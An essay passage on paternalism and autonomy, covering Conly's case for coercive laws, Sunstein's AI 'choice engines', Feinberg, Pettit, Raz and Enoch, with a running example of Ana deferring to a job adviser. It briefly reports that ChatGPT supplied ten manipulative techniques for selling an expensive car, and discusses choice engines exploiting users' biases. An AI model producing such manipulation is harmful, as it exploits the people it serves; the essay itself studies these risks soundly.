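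Opponents usually accept a few paternalistic laws, such as those on seat belts and prescription medicines, and then look for a principle that rules out the rest. Conly thinks no such principle exists. People can be more or less informed, and their actions can be more or less voluntary. A tax that makes cigarettes too expensive for a smoker to afford stops him just as a ban would. So the question in each case is whether intervening does more good than harm.

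An obvious objection is that officials are prone to the same errors of judgement as everyone else. Conly agrees and sees this as a reason for democracy, because no group can claim a right to rule on the grounds that it avoids these errors. Conly also thinks people judge better when they aren't facing the temptation themselves. A legislator who can't resist dessert may still write a sensible rule about portion sizes. This is plausible for temptation, but less so for errors such as overconfidence, which could affect a legislator's judgement about whether the rule will work.

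### Conly's conditions and examples

Conly sets four conditions for a coercive law. It must prevent something that really conflicts with people's own long-term goals, not just something vulgar or silly. It must stop the activity, and stopping it must achieve the law's purpose. Its benefits must outweigh its drawbacks, including the distress of people who resent it. And it must be the most efficient measure available, which isn't always the gentlest, since some people would rather have a ban than constant nagging.

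New York City's ban on trans-fats in restaurants, which began in 2008, easily meets these conditions. Trans-fats greatly increase the risk of heart disease, and hardly anyone likes them for their taste. The city first spent a year trying to persuade restaurants to stop using them, but about half still did at the end of the year, the same as before. After the ban, fewer than 2% did. We can learn little from this about how well persuasion works on people who are harming themselves, because the city was trying to persuade restaurants, which were harming their customers, and most customers didn't know which fat the restaurants used.

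The conditions rule out some laws. In 2010 New York asked for permission to stop people from buying soda with food stamps. Conly doubts that this would have worked, because soda is cheap enough to buy with cash. It would also have deprived people of something they really enjoy, and might have suggested that people on public assistance don't deserve small pleasures. Conly looks more favourably on limits to restaurant portions. People eat more when they get more, and they probably enjoy the fifty-second French fry much less than the first. But Conly notes that anyone still hungry could go back for more. A limit that allows this works much more like a nudge than a ban.

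Cigarettes are a harder test. Conly says that smokers typically wish they had never started, so a ban would serve their own goals, and that about 20% of American adults still smoked around 2012 despite taxes and education. The rate has since roughly halved without a ban, so gentler methods may have been able to reduce smoking further than Conly thought, although e-cigarettes probably explain some of the fall. It is also unclear whether a ban would work. Conly opposes banning alcohol, partly because Prohibition failed, and a cigarette ban could create a black market too.

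Requiring people to save for retirement would address the main weakness of automatic enrolment in a pension plan, that people can opt out and save nothing. But someone with high-interest debts may do better to pay them off first, and someone who is terminally ill has little reason to save for old age. The requirement would need exceptions for such people, and the government would have to identify them.

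Dworkin raises the problem of punishment. A reckless driver has endangered other people, which helps justify punishing him, but a motorcyclist without a helmet has mainly endangered himself, and it seems odd to protect him by fining or jailing him. Conly would leave smokers alone and outlaw the production and import of cigarettes. Dworkin agrees this is better, but notes that the state would then be jailing manufacturers for selling people something they want, on the grounds that the buyers are bad at making decisions.

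### People who don't want what would make them happiest

Conly describes the purpose of these laws in two ways. In the newspaper essay *The nanny state*, Conly says the government is supposed to "help us get where we want to go". In a short piece for Cambridge University Press, Conly asks why people should be allowed to make choices that significantly reduce their chances of happiness. These purposes can conflict, because people don't always want what would make them happiest. A man of twenty may know all about heart disease and still order the large fries every day, because he doesn't much care what happens to him at seventy. If the government's job is to help him get what he wants, he hasn't made a mistake for it to correct, but it may have to stop him if its job is to make him happier over his whole life.

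Dworkin lists people who put something else ahead of their health, including Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood transfusions, cancer patients who refuse chemotherapy to preserve their fertility, and athletes who take risky drugs to perform better. These people need not be mistaken about how to reach their goals. Conly's first condition, that a law must serve people's actual goals, protects them in principle, but a ban applies to everyone. In a *New York Times* essay quoted by Reason, Conly concedes that a 32-ounce soda is the right choice for some people, but argues that laws have to be sensitive to the needs of the majority. Even a good law of this kind will therefore leave some people worse off by their own standards, and Conly has to hope that their losses are small.

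### Sunstein's choice engines

Cass Sunstein thinks AI could reduce this problem by treating different people differently. In *Brave New World?* (2025), he describes choice engines, which learn something about a person and then recommend what to choose. A choice engine could tell a car buyer which model would suit her best, or enrol an employee in the pension plan most likely to suit someone of her age and income.

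The main purpose is to reduce "internalities", the harms people do to their future selves. The word is modelled on "externalities", which are harms to others, such as pollution. One cause of internalities is present bias, a tendency to give future harms and benefits less weight than any reasonable discount rate would justify. Sunstein acknowledges that this assumes a person's present and future selves are the same person, so that ignoring one's future is a mistake. On that assumption, the twenty-year-old with the fries may be making a mistake even though he doesn't care about being seventy. Sunstein can therefore justify helping him more easily than Conly can, but only by holding him to a standard he may not share.

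Choice engines can be more or less paternalistic. One that just lists suitable pension plans isn't paternalistic. A moderately paternalistic one might make an employee click through several warnings before she could choose a plan with high fees, and a highly paternalistic one might not let her choose it. Sunstein generally favours letting people opt out, because people care about different things. But he treats freedom of choice as a presumption that large enough internalities could override.

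Sunstein also describes how choice engines could go wrong. If they know only a few facts about each person, they may be as crude as a law that treats everyone alike. Language models show some human biases and may have other, undiscovered ones. The people who build choice engines may also want to exploit buyers' biases instead of correcting them. In 2024 Sunstein asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling people an expensive car, and it produced ten techniques and some remarks about ethics that a dishonest seller could ignore. Sunstein wants the law to police deception and manipulation, and perhaps to prohibit hidden fees and options that are worse than another in every respect. The abstract of Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, states that illiberal AI "is in place" already.

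### Choosing a car

Sunstein gives the example of a car that costs $800 more than the alternative but saves $8,000 in fuel over ten years. If the savings are spread evenly and discounted at 4% a year, they are worth about $6,500 today, so the efficient car is a much better buy if the two cars are otherwise alike.

Sunstein cites a study by Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues of how buyers responded when the fuel economy figures for some cars were corrected. Buyers behaved as if a dollar of future fuel costs, already discounted at 4%, was worth only 16 to 39 cents. Buyers like these would value the $6,500 of savings at between about $1,000 and $2,500. That is more than $800, so they would still buy the efficient car. Present bias of this size would matter only if the choice were closer.

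Suppose instead that the efficient car costs $4,000 more. Someone who drives a lot would still come out about $2,500 ahead by buying it, but a buyer with this bias would turn it down. Someone who drives half as much would save only about $3,250 in fuel, and so would lose about $750. Suppose also that there are 100 buyers, 60 who drive a lot and 40 who drive half as much. Left alone, they would all buy the cheaper car. The table compares two policies, one in which the government allows only the efficient car and one in which a choice engine asks people how much they drive and recommends a car.

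| | 60 who drive a lot | 40 who drive less | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the efficient car is allowed | +$150,000 | −$30,000 | +$120,000 |
| Choice engine, everyone follows it | +$150,000 | $0 | +$150,000 |
| Choice engine, half of the 60 follow it | +$75,000 | $0 | +$75,000 |

The choice engine does better than the law if more than 48 of the 60 follow its advice. If the gap between the two groups were smaller, even more of them would have to follow it, and if more people drove very little, fewer would. So much of the disagreement between Conly and Sunstein is about how much people differ and how often they take good advice, which are questions of fact. In a review that First Things quotes, Sunstein describes Conly's view as resting on "pragmatic judgments about the costs and benefits" of intervening, and much of his own argument rests on similar judgments.

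The example assumes that the cars are otherwise alike. A buyer who turns down the efficient car may be ignoring future fuel costs, or she may like the other car's acceleration. We can't tell which from her choice alone. The same uncertainty affects policy. The Obama administration estimated that its fuel economy standards would bring $633 billion in benefits, 84% of it from drivers' savings on fuel. If drivers had already considered those savings and still preferred other cars, it isn't clear that the savings should count as a benefit of the standards. A choice engine could include questions about what people like in a car. But when Sunstein asked ChatGPT in 2024 for a mid-size car with good fuel economy, he got a list of seven models and an offer to refine it, with no question about how far he drives.

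Conly and Sunstein also give different reasons for limiting intervention. For Conly, liberty is one benefit among others, and a law that meets the four conditions needs no further justification. Sunstein's main reason for letting people opt out is that they differ in ways a regulator may not know about. That reason weakens as choice engines improve. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein traces the case for free choice to Mill's and Hayek's views about knowledge, and Brendan McCord, in the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, reads Sunstein as arguing that AI disrupts this case "by knowing better". If an engine knew exactly what Ana cared about and how each job would turn out, people's differences would no longer explain why she should be free to ignore its advice. Sunstein also appeals to autonomy and dignity, which might explain it, but Conly thinks people overrate those values.

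### Does steering work?

The studies Sunstein discusses suggest that nudges often change behavior, but not always among the people who need to change. Evidence suggests that calorie labels help people make better food choices, but they seem to have more effect on people who already have good self-control, and may leave people with less self-control feeling ashamed. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks show a similar pattern, and the average person in one large sample said they would pay about a dollar to avoid seeing them. Home energy reports save people money on average, and the average person would pay something to receive them, but some would pay to avoid receiving them.

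An average effect can hide who gained and who lost. If a label persuades healthy people to give up a drink they enjoy but does nothing for people with diabetes, consumption falls and nobody is better off. So a large effect on behaviour wouldn't show that people's lives had improved, and a small one could be worthwhile if it reached the people who stood to benefit.

The evidence on cars is mixed. When fuel prices change, buyers change which cars they choose, which suggests that they pay attention to fuel costs. Researchers who tried hard to inform buyers about fuel economy found that they chose the same cars as before. Perhaps the buyers already knew enough, and a nudge had little to correct. Or perhaps they were biased in a way that information can't fix, as Conly would expect. Yet many people buy ordinary cars when a hybrid would save them money and the ordinary car has no obvious advantage.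 Drivers see fuel prices every time they fill up but rarely buy a car, so they may respond sensibly to prices and still undervalue unfamiliar technology.

This evidence gives moderate support to the claim that steering can change behaviour and much weaker support to the claim that it makes people better off. It also isn't direct evidence about choice engines, since most of these interventions gave everyone the same message. Personalization might help reach the right people, but an engine that can identify people with poor self-control still has to get them to follow its advice, and labels seem to fail with this group.

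Defaults may do better because they don't require attention or willpower. An employee who never gets round to choosing a pension plan will still end up in one. But the same inertia may keep someone in a plan that is bad for them, so the right to opt out offers less protection when inertia makes a default more effective.

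## Autonomy as non-interference

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that some decisions belong to the person whose life they affect, however much good it would do to steer them. If Ana's choice of job is one of these decisions, the adviser may not overrule her, even if the adviser would pick the better job every time.

### Personal sovereignty

In *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, Feinberg (1983) proposed thinking of a person as we usually think of an independent country, an idea he developed further in *Harm to Self* (1986). Peru has the right to govern its own territory, and its neighbours can't take over a province just because they would run it better. Home rule is different because a government grants it to a region and can take it back, whereas nobody granted Peru its independence as a favour. An employer who lets Ana choose her own hours has given her something like home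 rule, but her right to decide where she works is more like Peru's independence.

A person's borders are harder to draw than a country's. Feinberg includes the person's body, some space around it, their property, and major decisions about how to live, such as what to study, whether to marry and "what career to enter". As a rough guide, he uses Mill's distinction between decisions that mainly affect the person making them and decisions that directly affect others. He describes a bachelor who works hard all day and drinks himself into a stupor alone every evening. The drinking may sadden his colleagues and keep him from doing something more useful, but Feinberg thinks these effects are too indirect to make it anyone else's business.

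Inside these borders, a person's consent is necessary and sufficient. A surgeon may not sterilize a woman who hasn't agreed to it. If she wants the operation and the surgeon is willing, the state may not forbid it on the grounds that her choice is foolish.

Feinberg also thinks sovereignty is all or nothing. A foreign fishing boat in a country's waters violates its sovereignty just as a squadron of fighter jets in its airspace does, although the jets are a more serious matter. So people who want to allow seat-belt laws would do better to argue that autonomy covers only major decisions, and that wearing a seat belt isn't one, than to argue that these laws invade autonomy only a little. Choosing a job is a major decision, so on this view the adviser can't justify overruling Ana by calculating that the 20 points she would gain outweigh what she would lose by not choosing for herself. Ana may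 still make that calculation herself and decide to defer.

Mill mostly derives a person's right to decide for themselves from their own good, so a better-informed adviser threatens that right. Feinberg prefers to treat the right as no less basic than the person's good, and to give it priority when the two conflict.

He admits that he can't prove this and asks his readers to imagine being overruled. They would be glad to hear that they had a fact wrong, but they would not want someone else's values to replace their own in a disagreement about what matters in life or which risks are worth taking. People also sometimes knowingly give up part of their own good for someone else or for a cause.

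Ana's case doesn't fit this argument very well. She and the adviser agree about what would make a job better for her, so the adviser wouldn't be replacing her values. The adviser is better at judging how a job will turn out, but there is no single fact to correct. Some people in her position might later be glad that someone had overruled them. Feinberg replies that people who regret a choice may still not regret that nobody stopped them from making it. I find this easy to believe about a disappointing job, but harder about a mistake that ruins someone's life.

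### Soft and hard paternalism

Feinberg did allow one kind of interference. In Mill's example, a man is about to cross a bridge and may not know it is unsafe. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, he speaks only Japanese, so bystanders can't warn him. Soft paternalists would hold him back until they could find out whether he knew. If he knew and still wanted to cross, they would have to let him. Hard paternalists think it is sometimes right to keep holding him back even then.

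For soft paternalists, the important question is whether a choice is voluntary. Arneson (2005), in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, explains that Feinberg treats voluntariness as a matter of degree. A choice is less voluntary if the person is under pressure, is mistaken about a relevant fact, reasons badly, is too upset to think clearly or hasn't thought carefully. Hardly any choice is free of all these flaws, so Feinberg requires only that a choice be "voluntary enough", and he sets a higher standard when the harm would be severe or irreversible.

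On this view, the adviser could hold Ana's acceptance letter overnight if she had signed it drunk, or, if she didn't know the firm was bankrupt, until she found out. Once she was sober and informed, the adviser would have to send it. Conly's proposed cigarette ban is harder to classify. A soft paternalist might be able to support it if the errors Conly describes make smoking less than voluntary, but only a hard paternalist could support it if smokers understand the risk well enough and smoke anyway.

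Soft paternalism may permit more interference than it first seems to. Begon (2016), in *Recent Work on Paternalism*, points out that people have used it to defend stopping someone just to check whether a choice is voluntary, and even banning an activity because people often take it up involuntarily. Officials also have to decide how voluntary a choice must be before they leave it alone. If they already distrust some group, they may be too quick to conclude that its members' choices aren't voluntary enough.

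Arneson argues that soft paternalism is an unstable compromise. Comparing a person's autonomy to a country's sovereignty seems to support a stricter view, on which nobody may interfere with a competent adult's choice even if it rests on a mistake. The United States may not send troops into Mexico even if the Mexican government has based its domestic policies on demonstrably false theories, and it is unclear why a person's deluded choices should be less protected than a country's. Some people also like being impetuous and may resent a demand that they think carefully before taking a risk.

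Soft paternalists presumably reject the stricter view because it lets people come to serious harm, but their own view allows equally serious harm when people's choices are slightly more voluntary. Arneson imagines Tom, a young man who wants to end his life over a disappointment, such as failing to get a job he had hoped for. Tom is competent and knows that he would get over it. Feinberg's principles imply that it would be wrong to stop him by force, which Arneson finds very hard to accept.

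Feinberg often responded to examples like this by looking for another reason to interfere. For example, he could defend a law that requires people to wear red in the woods during hunting season on the grounds that some walkers would forget the danger, the public might have to pay for their treatment, and a hunter who shot someone would suffer too. Arneson then supposes that every walker knows the risk and has insurance, and that the hunters would feel no guilt. He still thinks the law is a good one, because it protects the walkers.

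Arneson also asks who benefits from a right against interference. People who choose well would gain little from paternalistic laws, while people who choose badly, who tend to have worse lives already, could gain a lot. So he suspects that opposition to paternalism is "an ideology of the good choosers". One possible reply is that people who choose badly can get much of the same benefit by deferring willingly. This would help Ana, who knows that the adviser does better, but not someone who also judges badly whom to trust.

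These objections are strongest against the claim that sovereignty always takes priority. Arneson points out that any right can protect something trivial in a particular case, and that the good at stake can be enormous. But someone who would restrain Tom can consistently think that the adviser should not hide Ana's letter, since she stands to lose far less and can probably change jobs later. Anyone who takes this position gives up Feinberg's all-or-nothing view and has to explain why the right carries any weight when the intervention is kind and correct.

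### What could be wrong with a kind and correct intervention?

One answer is that interference restricts people's freedom, but an example in *Paternalism and Rights* (Groll, 2018) suggests that this is incomplete. Fatima loves loud concerts, and her doctors say she may lose her hearing within a year if she keeps attending them without earplugs. On the night of a concert, her friend Rob hides her car keys. In a second version, she needs to borrow Rob's car, and he hides his keys because he knows she would take the car without permission. Rob is entitled to keep his car to himself, so he hasn't violated her property rights, but he still seems to be treating her paternalistically.

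Seana Shiffrin's account can explain both versions. On this account, Rob acts paternalistically because he substitutes his judgement for Fatima's about something that is hers to control, and does so because he thinks his is better. He need not be trying to help her. Begon describes Shiffrin's example of someone at a conference who interrupts another person's question because he thinks he can put it more eloquently. Shiffrin thinks people who act this way disrespect the capacities that make someone an autonomous agent.

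Jonathan Quong's account is narrower. He defines paternalism as trying to promote someone's good because of a negative judgement about her ability to promote it herself, even with the relevant information. His example is refusing to lend a friend £50 for fear that the friend will spend it on heroin. He thinks such acts are presumptively wrong because they treat an adult as unable to pursue his own good, and therefore as having a lower status.

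Both accounts fit the ordinary busybody, who overrates his own judgement and underrates everyone else's. Ana's adviser is a harder case, because the adviser's belief that Ana will pick the worse job three times in ten is true, and Ana shares it. Enoch (2016), in *What's Wrong with Paternalism*, asks what could be morally objectionable about such a belief if the evidence supports it. He defends evidentialism, the view that what people ought to believe depends only on their evidence, against the objection that people need stronger evidence before they think badly of one another. Even if the objection were right, the adviser could meet the higher standard by watching Ana make more decisions.

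In *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, Enoch and Spectre deny that anyone wrongs another person just by believing something. They describe a person who has been successfully fighting a drinking problem. A colleague spills wine on the person's sleeve, and at home their partner smells it and concludes that they are drinking again. The person would understandably be hurt, but on Enoch and Spectre's view, the partner's belief alone does not wrong them.

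Shiffrin and Quong can reply that their accounts are about people who act on such beliefs. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why the adviser shouldn't act on a low opinion of Ana's judgement if that opinion is accurate.

Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, offers an answer by distinguishing two ways a person's will can be decisive. Ana's will is "substantively" decisive if the adviser treats her wishes as an important consideration and follows them whenever they outweigh the others. It is "structurally" decisive if the adviser treats her decision as settling the matter because it is hers. Groll thinks competent adults are owed the second kind of treatment. Suppose a doctor fears that an unconscious patient will refuse surgery, and so operates before he wakes up. Even if the patient would have agreed, the doctor has treated him paternalistically by not letting him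 settle the question.

Van Oosterum notes that Groll and Enoch both rely on something very like Raz's exclusionary reasons. Just as Ana sets aside her own view of the commute when she defers, an adviser who respects her decision sets aside the fact that she often chooses badly. The adviser can still believe this and tell her so, but can't use it as a reason to overrule her.

This answer works even when the decider's low opinion is true. In the LSE essay *Identity Threat*, Ursula may admit that Tina is better equipped to choose where Ursula should study. Ursula can still resent being steered, because being a better judge of universities doesn't entitle Tina to guide her choices. Groll later said that criticisms, including Enoch's, had "more or less" convinced him that a disrespectful motive doesn't explain what is wrong with paternalism. He now thinks paternalism is wrong because competent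 adults have a right to be the only ones who act solely or overridingly for their own good. Others may help them only with authorization.

It is less clear where this right comes from. Groll suggests it might protect people's important interests, or people might have it because they are rational and can set their own goals. If it exists to protect their interests, a sufficiently good adviser could again raise doubts about it. If it comes from their status as rational adults, the adviser's record is irrelevant, but this may not persuade people who don't already accept the right. *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights* (2022) argues that Groll has identified the wrong right. Groll doesn't claim that the right is absolute, so he could allow someone to restrain Tom.

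### Deferring willingly

If autonomy is a right against unauthorized interference, Ana loses none of it by asking the adviser to choose. Her request gives the adviser the authorization that Rob lacked. In Feinberg's terms, she is like a government that grants a region home rule. The adviser makes the decision, but Ana keeps her full authority and can take the decision back. If the adviser makes the same choice without asking, Ana has a complaint even if she ends up in the better job.

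Authorization needn't be explicit. Groll thinks romantic partners give each other some leeway to look after one another, and students let a professor demand drafts they would rather not write. But this leeway has limits. Ana may have authorized her adviser to rule out jobs with terrible bosses, but not to reject an offer in her name.

Deferring may leave Ana with fewer options, at least for a while. Feinberg would not count this as a loss of autonomy. He distinguishes the right to govern oneself from freedom, which he understands as having open options. Freedom is one good among many, and people may trade some of it for other goods, including contentment. He imagines someone dragged out of a police state to a liberal democracy. She has many more options afterwards, but the people who dragged her there have violated her autonomy.

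Refusing to let people defer can also be paternalistic. Shiffrin thinks it can be paternalistic to give someone options she has asked not to have, for instance because the giver thinks facing them would improve her character. An AI model might be paternalistic in the same way if it handed a decision back to a user because making it would be good for her. This objection would not apply if the model handed the decision back because it was too unreliable to choose well, since it would be acting on doubt about its own judgement rather than hers.

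Feinberg even accepts that a person may voluntarily give up her right to govern herself, just as a country may give up its sovereignty. If the Canadian parliament voted unanimously to join the United States, and other countries used threats to stop it, he thinks Canada could fairly complain that they had violated its sovereignty. So Feinberg's view explains why the adviser needs Ana's consent at the start, but not why she should keep the power to withdraw it.

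### The kind master

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to care about that power. He argues that freedom requires more than an absence of interference. A slave may have a kind master who never gives him an order or hits him, but the master could start at any time, so the slave lives as he likes only because the master allows it. Pettit calls this domination, which means being subject to someone's power to interfere arbitrarily in one's choices. To be free, people need protection from such power as well as from its use.

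Pettit also points out that a slave could avoid interference by flattering his master. If freedom were only the absence of interference, the slave could make himself free this way, which seems absurd. He would still have to watch the master's moods and be careful what he said.

Power over someone isn't domination if that person controls how it is used. In one of Pettit's later examples, you give a friend the key to your alcohol cupboard and tell her to return it only at a day's notice. When you ask for it that evening, she refuses. She is interfering with you, but on your terms, and you can end the arrangement by giving notice. Ana could similarly ask her adviser to ignore any change of mind in the first 24 hours, because she knows a large salary tends to distract her.

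Critics including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that freedom depends on how likely interference is. They think a slave whose master will almost certainly never interfere is less unfree than Pettit suggests, and that most real masters make people unfree because interference is a serious possibility. This disagreement matters for Ana because her adviser is assumed to be honest and caring. On the critics' view, she has little to worry about, because such an adviser is unlikely to interfere. On Pettit's view, she also needs to ask what the adviser could do if she wanted to stop deferring, and she can't learn that from the adviser's good record.

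Ana would need more than a contract clause saying that she may leave at any time. Employers would have to accept replies from her directly, and she would need to see their offers before the deadlines passed. If the adviser held all her references and correspondence, she would need to be able to get them back without the adviser's permission. She would also have to be able to afford to leave, and leaving mustn't expose her to retaliation by someone who knows a great deal about her. She would still have to be able to choose a job herself or find someone else to help, which might be difficult after years of leaving such decisions to the adviser.

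## Autonomy as self-governance

Ana could have all the protection that Feinberg and Pettit ask for and still never make an important decision. The choice of job is hers and nobody has the power to take it away, but she lets the adviser make it every time. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz described an autonomous person as "part author of his own life". On his view, Ana would have what she needs for an autonomous life but would not be living one.

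### Being part-author of a life

Burra (2016), in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, explains that Raz distinguished autonomy as a capacity from autonomy as an achievement. To have the capacity, a person needs certain mental abilities, such as being able to plan, along with an adequate range of options and independence from coercion and manipulation. She achieves autonomy by using that capacity to shape her life through her own decisions. People who think of autonomy as a set of rights care mainly about whether someone has the capacity, not whether she uses it. Raz thought the capacity was valuable only because using it is valuable.

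A life's history therefore matters. Raz wrote that an autonomous life is marked partly by "the way it became what it is". Two women could have the same job, friends and values, yet one could have a more autonomous life because she chose them and the other drifted into them.

Nobody is the sole author of their life, since people don't choose their parents, their native language or the economy they graduate into. But Enoch thinks we can see the value of authorship by looking at people who have very little of it. His examples are someone who stumbles into a career and never makes it her own, someone who lives in the only place that was ever open to him, and a cult member who follows the leader's detailed rules exactly and without question. Their lives may contain a lot of good, and the cult member may even have joined freely, but Enoch thinks they still lack something valuable. He isn't recommending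 self-sufficiency, because most people need others to live autonomously at all.

Making many choices isn't enough for autonomy either. Raz imagined a man trapped in a pit who can choose only among trivial things, and a hounded woman who can think only about staying alive. Both make choices all day, but Raz thought neither was autonomous. If Ana chose her own lunches and haircuts but let the adviser decide her career, her marriage and where she lives, she would be a little like the man in the pit, although she could take those decisions back whenever she wanted.

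In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall describes a case that is closer to having a perfect adviser. Someone has almost no options, but gets exactly the life they would have chosen, and gets it because they would have chosen it. Wall thinks this life is still deficient, even though it fits the person's values very well, because they have no control over it. Ana does have control, since she can refuse the job the adviser picks. The case suggests only that a good fit between her life and her values wouldn't be enough without that control.

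Wall also separates two senses of an autonomous life. It can be a life in which someone keeps making her own decisions, or a life that she chose autonomously at some point, whatever it was like afterwards. Mill believed that Mormon women entered polygamous marriages freely, and also that these marriages enslaved them. Their lives were autonomous only in the second sense. Wall prefers the first, because on the second a person could give up all her future decisions without losing any autonomy. By the first, Ana gives up very little autonomy by deferring about one job, while a woman who defers about everything for forty years gives up a great deal, even if she never regrets it.

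Wall assumes without argument that autonomy is part of well-being, so none of this should trouble someone who agrees with Valdman that having the final say has no value in itself. Raz's picture of authorship is also only a metaphor. To say what Ana loses by deferring, we need to know what makes someone the author of a choice.

### The bacon below eye level

Enoch offers an answer in his account of nudging. He imagines that he keeps kosher and cares deeply about it, but is sometimes weak-willed around bacon. He eats lunch every day at a cafeteria whose owner knows that people tend to pick food at eye level. The owner moves the bacon to a lower shelf to help him, and Enoch doesn't take any.

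The nudge doesn't reduce his sovereignty, because he can still have the bacon just by looking down. It doesn't alienate him either, since it helps him live by his own commitments. So if autonomy consisted only of these two values, the nudge would be harmless. But Enoch thinks it falls short of how autonomous people should ideally deal with one another.

He explains this by comparing the nudge with a day when the bacon is at eye level and he resists it. On that day, his lunch fits his commitments because the choice was his and he made it well. If someone asked why he didn't have the bacon, a good answer would be that it was up to him and he keeps kosher. On the day of the nudge, that answer would leave out the important fact that the owner had moved the bacon. He still had the final say, and his lunch still fits his commitments, but his having the final say no longer fully explains why it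 does.

| | He has the final say | His lunch fits his commitments | It fits because he had the final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| He sees the bacon and resists | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The owner moves the bacon to a lower shelf | Yes | Yes | Only partly |
| The owner stops him from taking the bacon | No | Yes | No |
| He gives in | Yes | No | No |

Enoch compares autonomy with archery, using an example from the philosopher Ernest Sosa. Suppose an archer shoots well, but one gust of wind blows her arrow off course and another blows it back. She has shown skill and hit the bullseye, but she didn't hit it because of her skill, so it isn't a full achievement. Sosa and others think knowledge has the same structure. If you check the time on a normally reliable clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago, you have good grounds for a true belief, but you are right by luck, and most philosophers would deny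 that you know the time. Enoch proposes that full autonomy is also an achievement of this kind. A person is fully autonomous only if she lives by her commitments because she had the say.

The analogy is imperfect because an archer's skill makes her more likely to hit the target, but having the final say doesn't make anyone more likely to live by their commitments. The man who gives in to the bacon has as much say as the man who resists. The man who resists has a good lunch because he had the say and used it well, so part of what Enoch values here seems to be self-control or good judgement. That makes the account more relevant to Ana, because she stops using her judgement when she defers.

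### What counts as the explanation

Every choice has many causes. A colleague's kind word that morning or the temperature in the cafeteria might have helped Enoch resist the bacon, and his parents' meeting was also a cause of his choice. Sunstein often points out that a cafeteria has to put food somewhere and a pension form has to have some default, so any way of presenting options influences people. If every outside cause reduced autonomy, nobody would have any.

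Enoch replies that he is asking what explains the choice, and that a good explanation includes only some of the choice's causes. When a house burns down, we usually mention the match and not the oxygen, although the fire needed both. If the fire were in a laboratory that is supposed to be free of oxygen, we would mention the oxygen. Similarly, a good explanation of why he skipped the bacon leaves out his parents, even though they are among the causes.

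The owner's intention can also affect the explanation. Suppose the owner puts the bacon on the lower shelf to increase profits, not to help anyone keep kosher. The effect on the customer is the same, but Enoch thinks the placement reduces the customer's autonomy much less, or not at all, because it usually wouldn't be worth mentioning in the explanation. Raz likewise thought that deliberate interference always invades a person's autonomy, while a natural obstacle that leaves her with the same options need not.

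On Enoch's account, a nudge reduces autonomy more when it has a larger effect. Suppose 100 customers keep kosher but are sometimes weak-willed. If the bacon is at eye level, 70 of them don't buy it, and if it is on the lower shelf, 90 don't. Assuming nobody buys bacon only because it is on the lower shelf, the placement made the difference for 20 of the 90, so the customers' own commitments explain most of the result. If only 10 would have resisted the bacon at eye level, the placement would explain most of it.

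But it is hard to see what the 70 who would have resisted anyway have lost. Enoch points out that we often can't tell who they are. A customer who leaves the bacon may not know whether he would have resisted it without the nudge. That uncertainty does seem like a loss, but he may still have governed himself even if he can't be sure that he did.

Enoch's reliance on what is worth mentioning also has the awkward result that people could lose less autonomy to nudges if nudges were everywhere. He allows that a nudge might not reduce autonomy where everyone takes nudging for granted and people wonder only why it works on some customers and not others. He suggests counting only some contexts, perhaps those relevant to the person whose autonomy is at stake, but admits he isn't sure how to draw the line.

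Enoch also needs to distinguish nudging from giving information. If someone tells him that a stew contains bacon and he doesn't eat it, a good explanation of his choice will mention what they told him, but nobody would say that they reduced his autonomy. Enoch answers that a person reasons with information, while a nudge arguably bypasses reasoning. This is sensible, but it is a different condition from the one about explanation, and it may not exclude every nudge. Parmer (2023) argues in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* that people can reason well when nudged, because many of the rules of thumb that nudges rely on are good ones. An employee who keeps the default pension plan because she assumes somebody competent chose it may be reasoning perfectly well. Parmer worries more about designers who use people's reasoning to lead them toward the designers' own ends. That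 worry would not apply to an adviser who wants only what is good for Ana.

Enoch thinks a nudge can reduce autonomy even if the person reasons well. If so, he can't rely on poor reasoning to explain why nudging differs from informing. His account seems most convincing in cases like that of the weak-willed customer, where the nudge achieves what the person's own will ideally should have.

### From nudging to deferring

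The account does explain why the ready-made acceptance form seemed to intrude on Ana's choice. She could take the other job, but if she signs the form, she gets the better one partly because the adviser filled it in.

Deferring is different because Ana asked for the recommendation. She ended up in such a suitable job because she chose a good adviser and did what the adviser recommended. The closest case in Enoch's article is a cafeteria with a sign at the entrance announcing that the salads are at eye level and the fries are just below. He thinks that a customer who goes in and eats a salad is less autonomous than one who chooses salad for the right reasons without a nudge. But she is more autonomous than she would be if the nudge were secret, because her decision to go in helps explain why she ate the salad. Similarly, he says that leaving his chocolate in the department office so that he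 won't eat it at his desk may be wise, but eating it in moderation with the box beside him would be a fuller achievement.

Ana probably loses a little autonomy by deferring to the adviser, but less than if the adviser secretly steered her to the same job. She deserves some credit if the job turns out well because she chose a good adviser, even though she didn't pick the job herself.

None of this shows that anyone wrongs Ana. Enoch holds that a nudge is wrong, at least on its face, only if the people involved owe each other better treatment. Suppose you know your partner is more agreeable after a good dinner, so you wait until then to suggest your favourite holiday. Enoch thinks partners owe it to each other not to bypass each other's reasoning entirely, but you needn't avoid smiling when you bring up the holiday. He thinks nudging yourself is rarely or never wrong, and open nudges that people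 agree to are often not wrong either. An adviser who chooses for Ana at her request presumably does nothing wrong. If she has a reason not to ask, it concerns her own good.

### Pension plans and partners

In his 2023 draft *Why Isn't (Purely) Epistemic Autonomy of Value?*, Enoch considers which decisions give people such a reason. He would happily let an expert choose his pension plan. All he wants from the decision is a good plan, and he knows an expert is more likely to find one. He thinks handing over the decision is compatible with his autonomy and may even be a way of exercising it.

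Choosing a romantic partner is different. Enoch imagines that his mother would choose better for him than he would. He thinks it would still make sense to insist on choosing, even if he ended up with a somewhat worse match. We can therefore test whether making a decision matters for its own sake by asking whether it would be reasonable to accept a worse result in order to make it yourself. Enoch thinks it would be for partners but not for pensions. The test is about what would be reasonable, so it differs from measuring what people actually give up to keep control.

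Choosing for yourself can mean giving up too much. Enoch thinks that if he were terrible at choosing partners and his mother could guarantee him eternal bliss, it might be rational to let her choose. For Ana, the question is again whether choosing for herself is worth 20 points.

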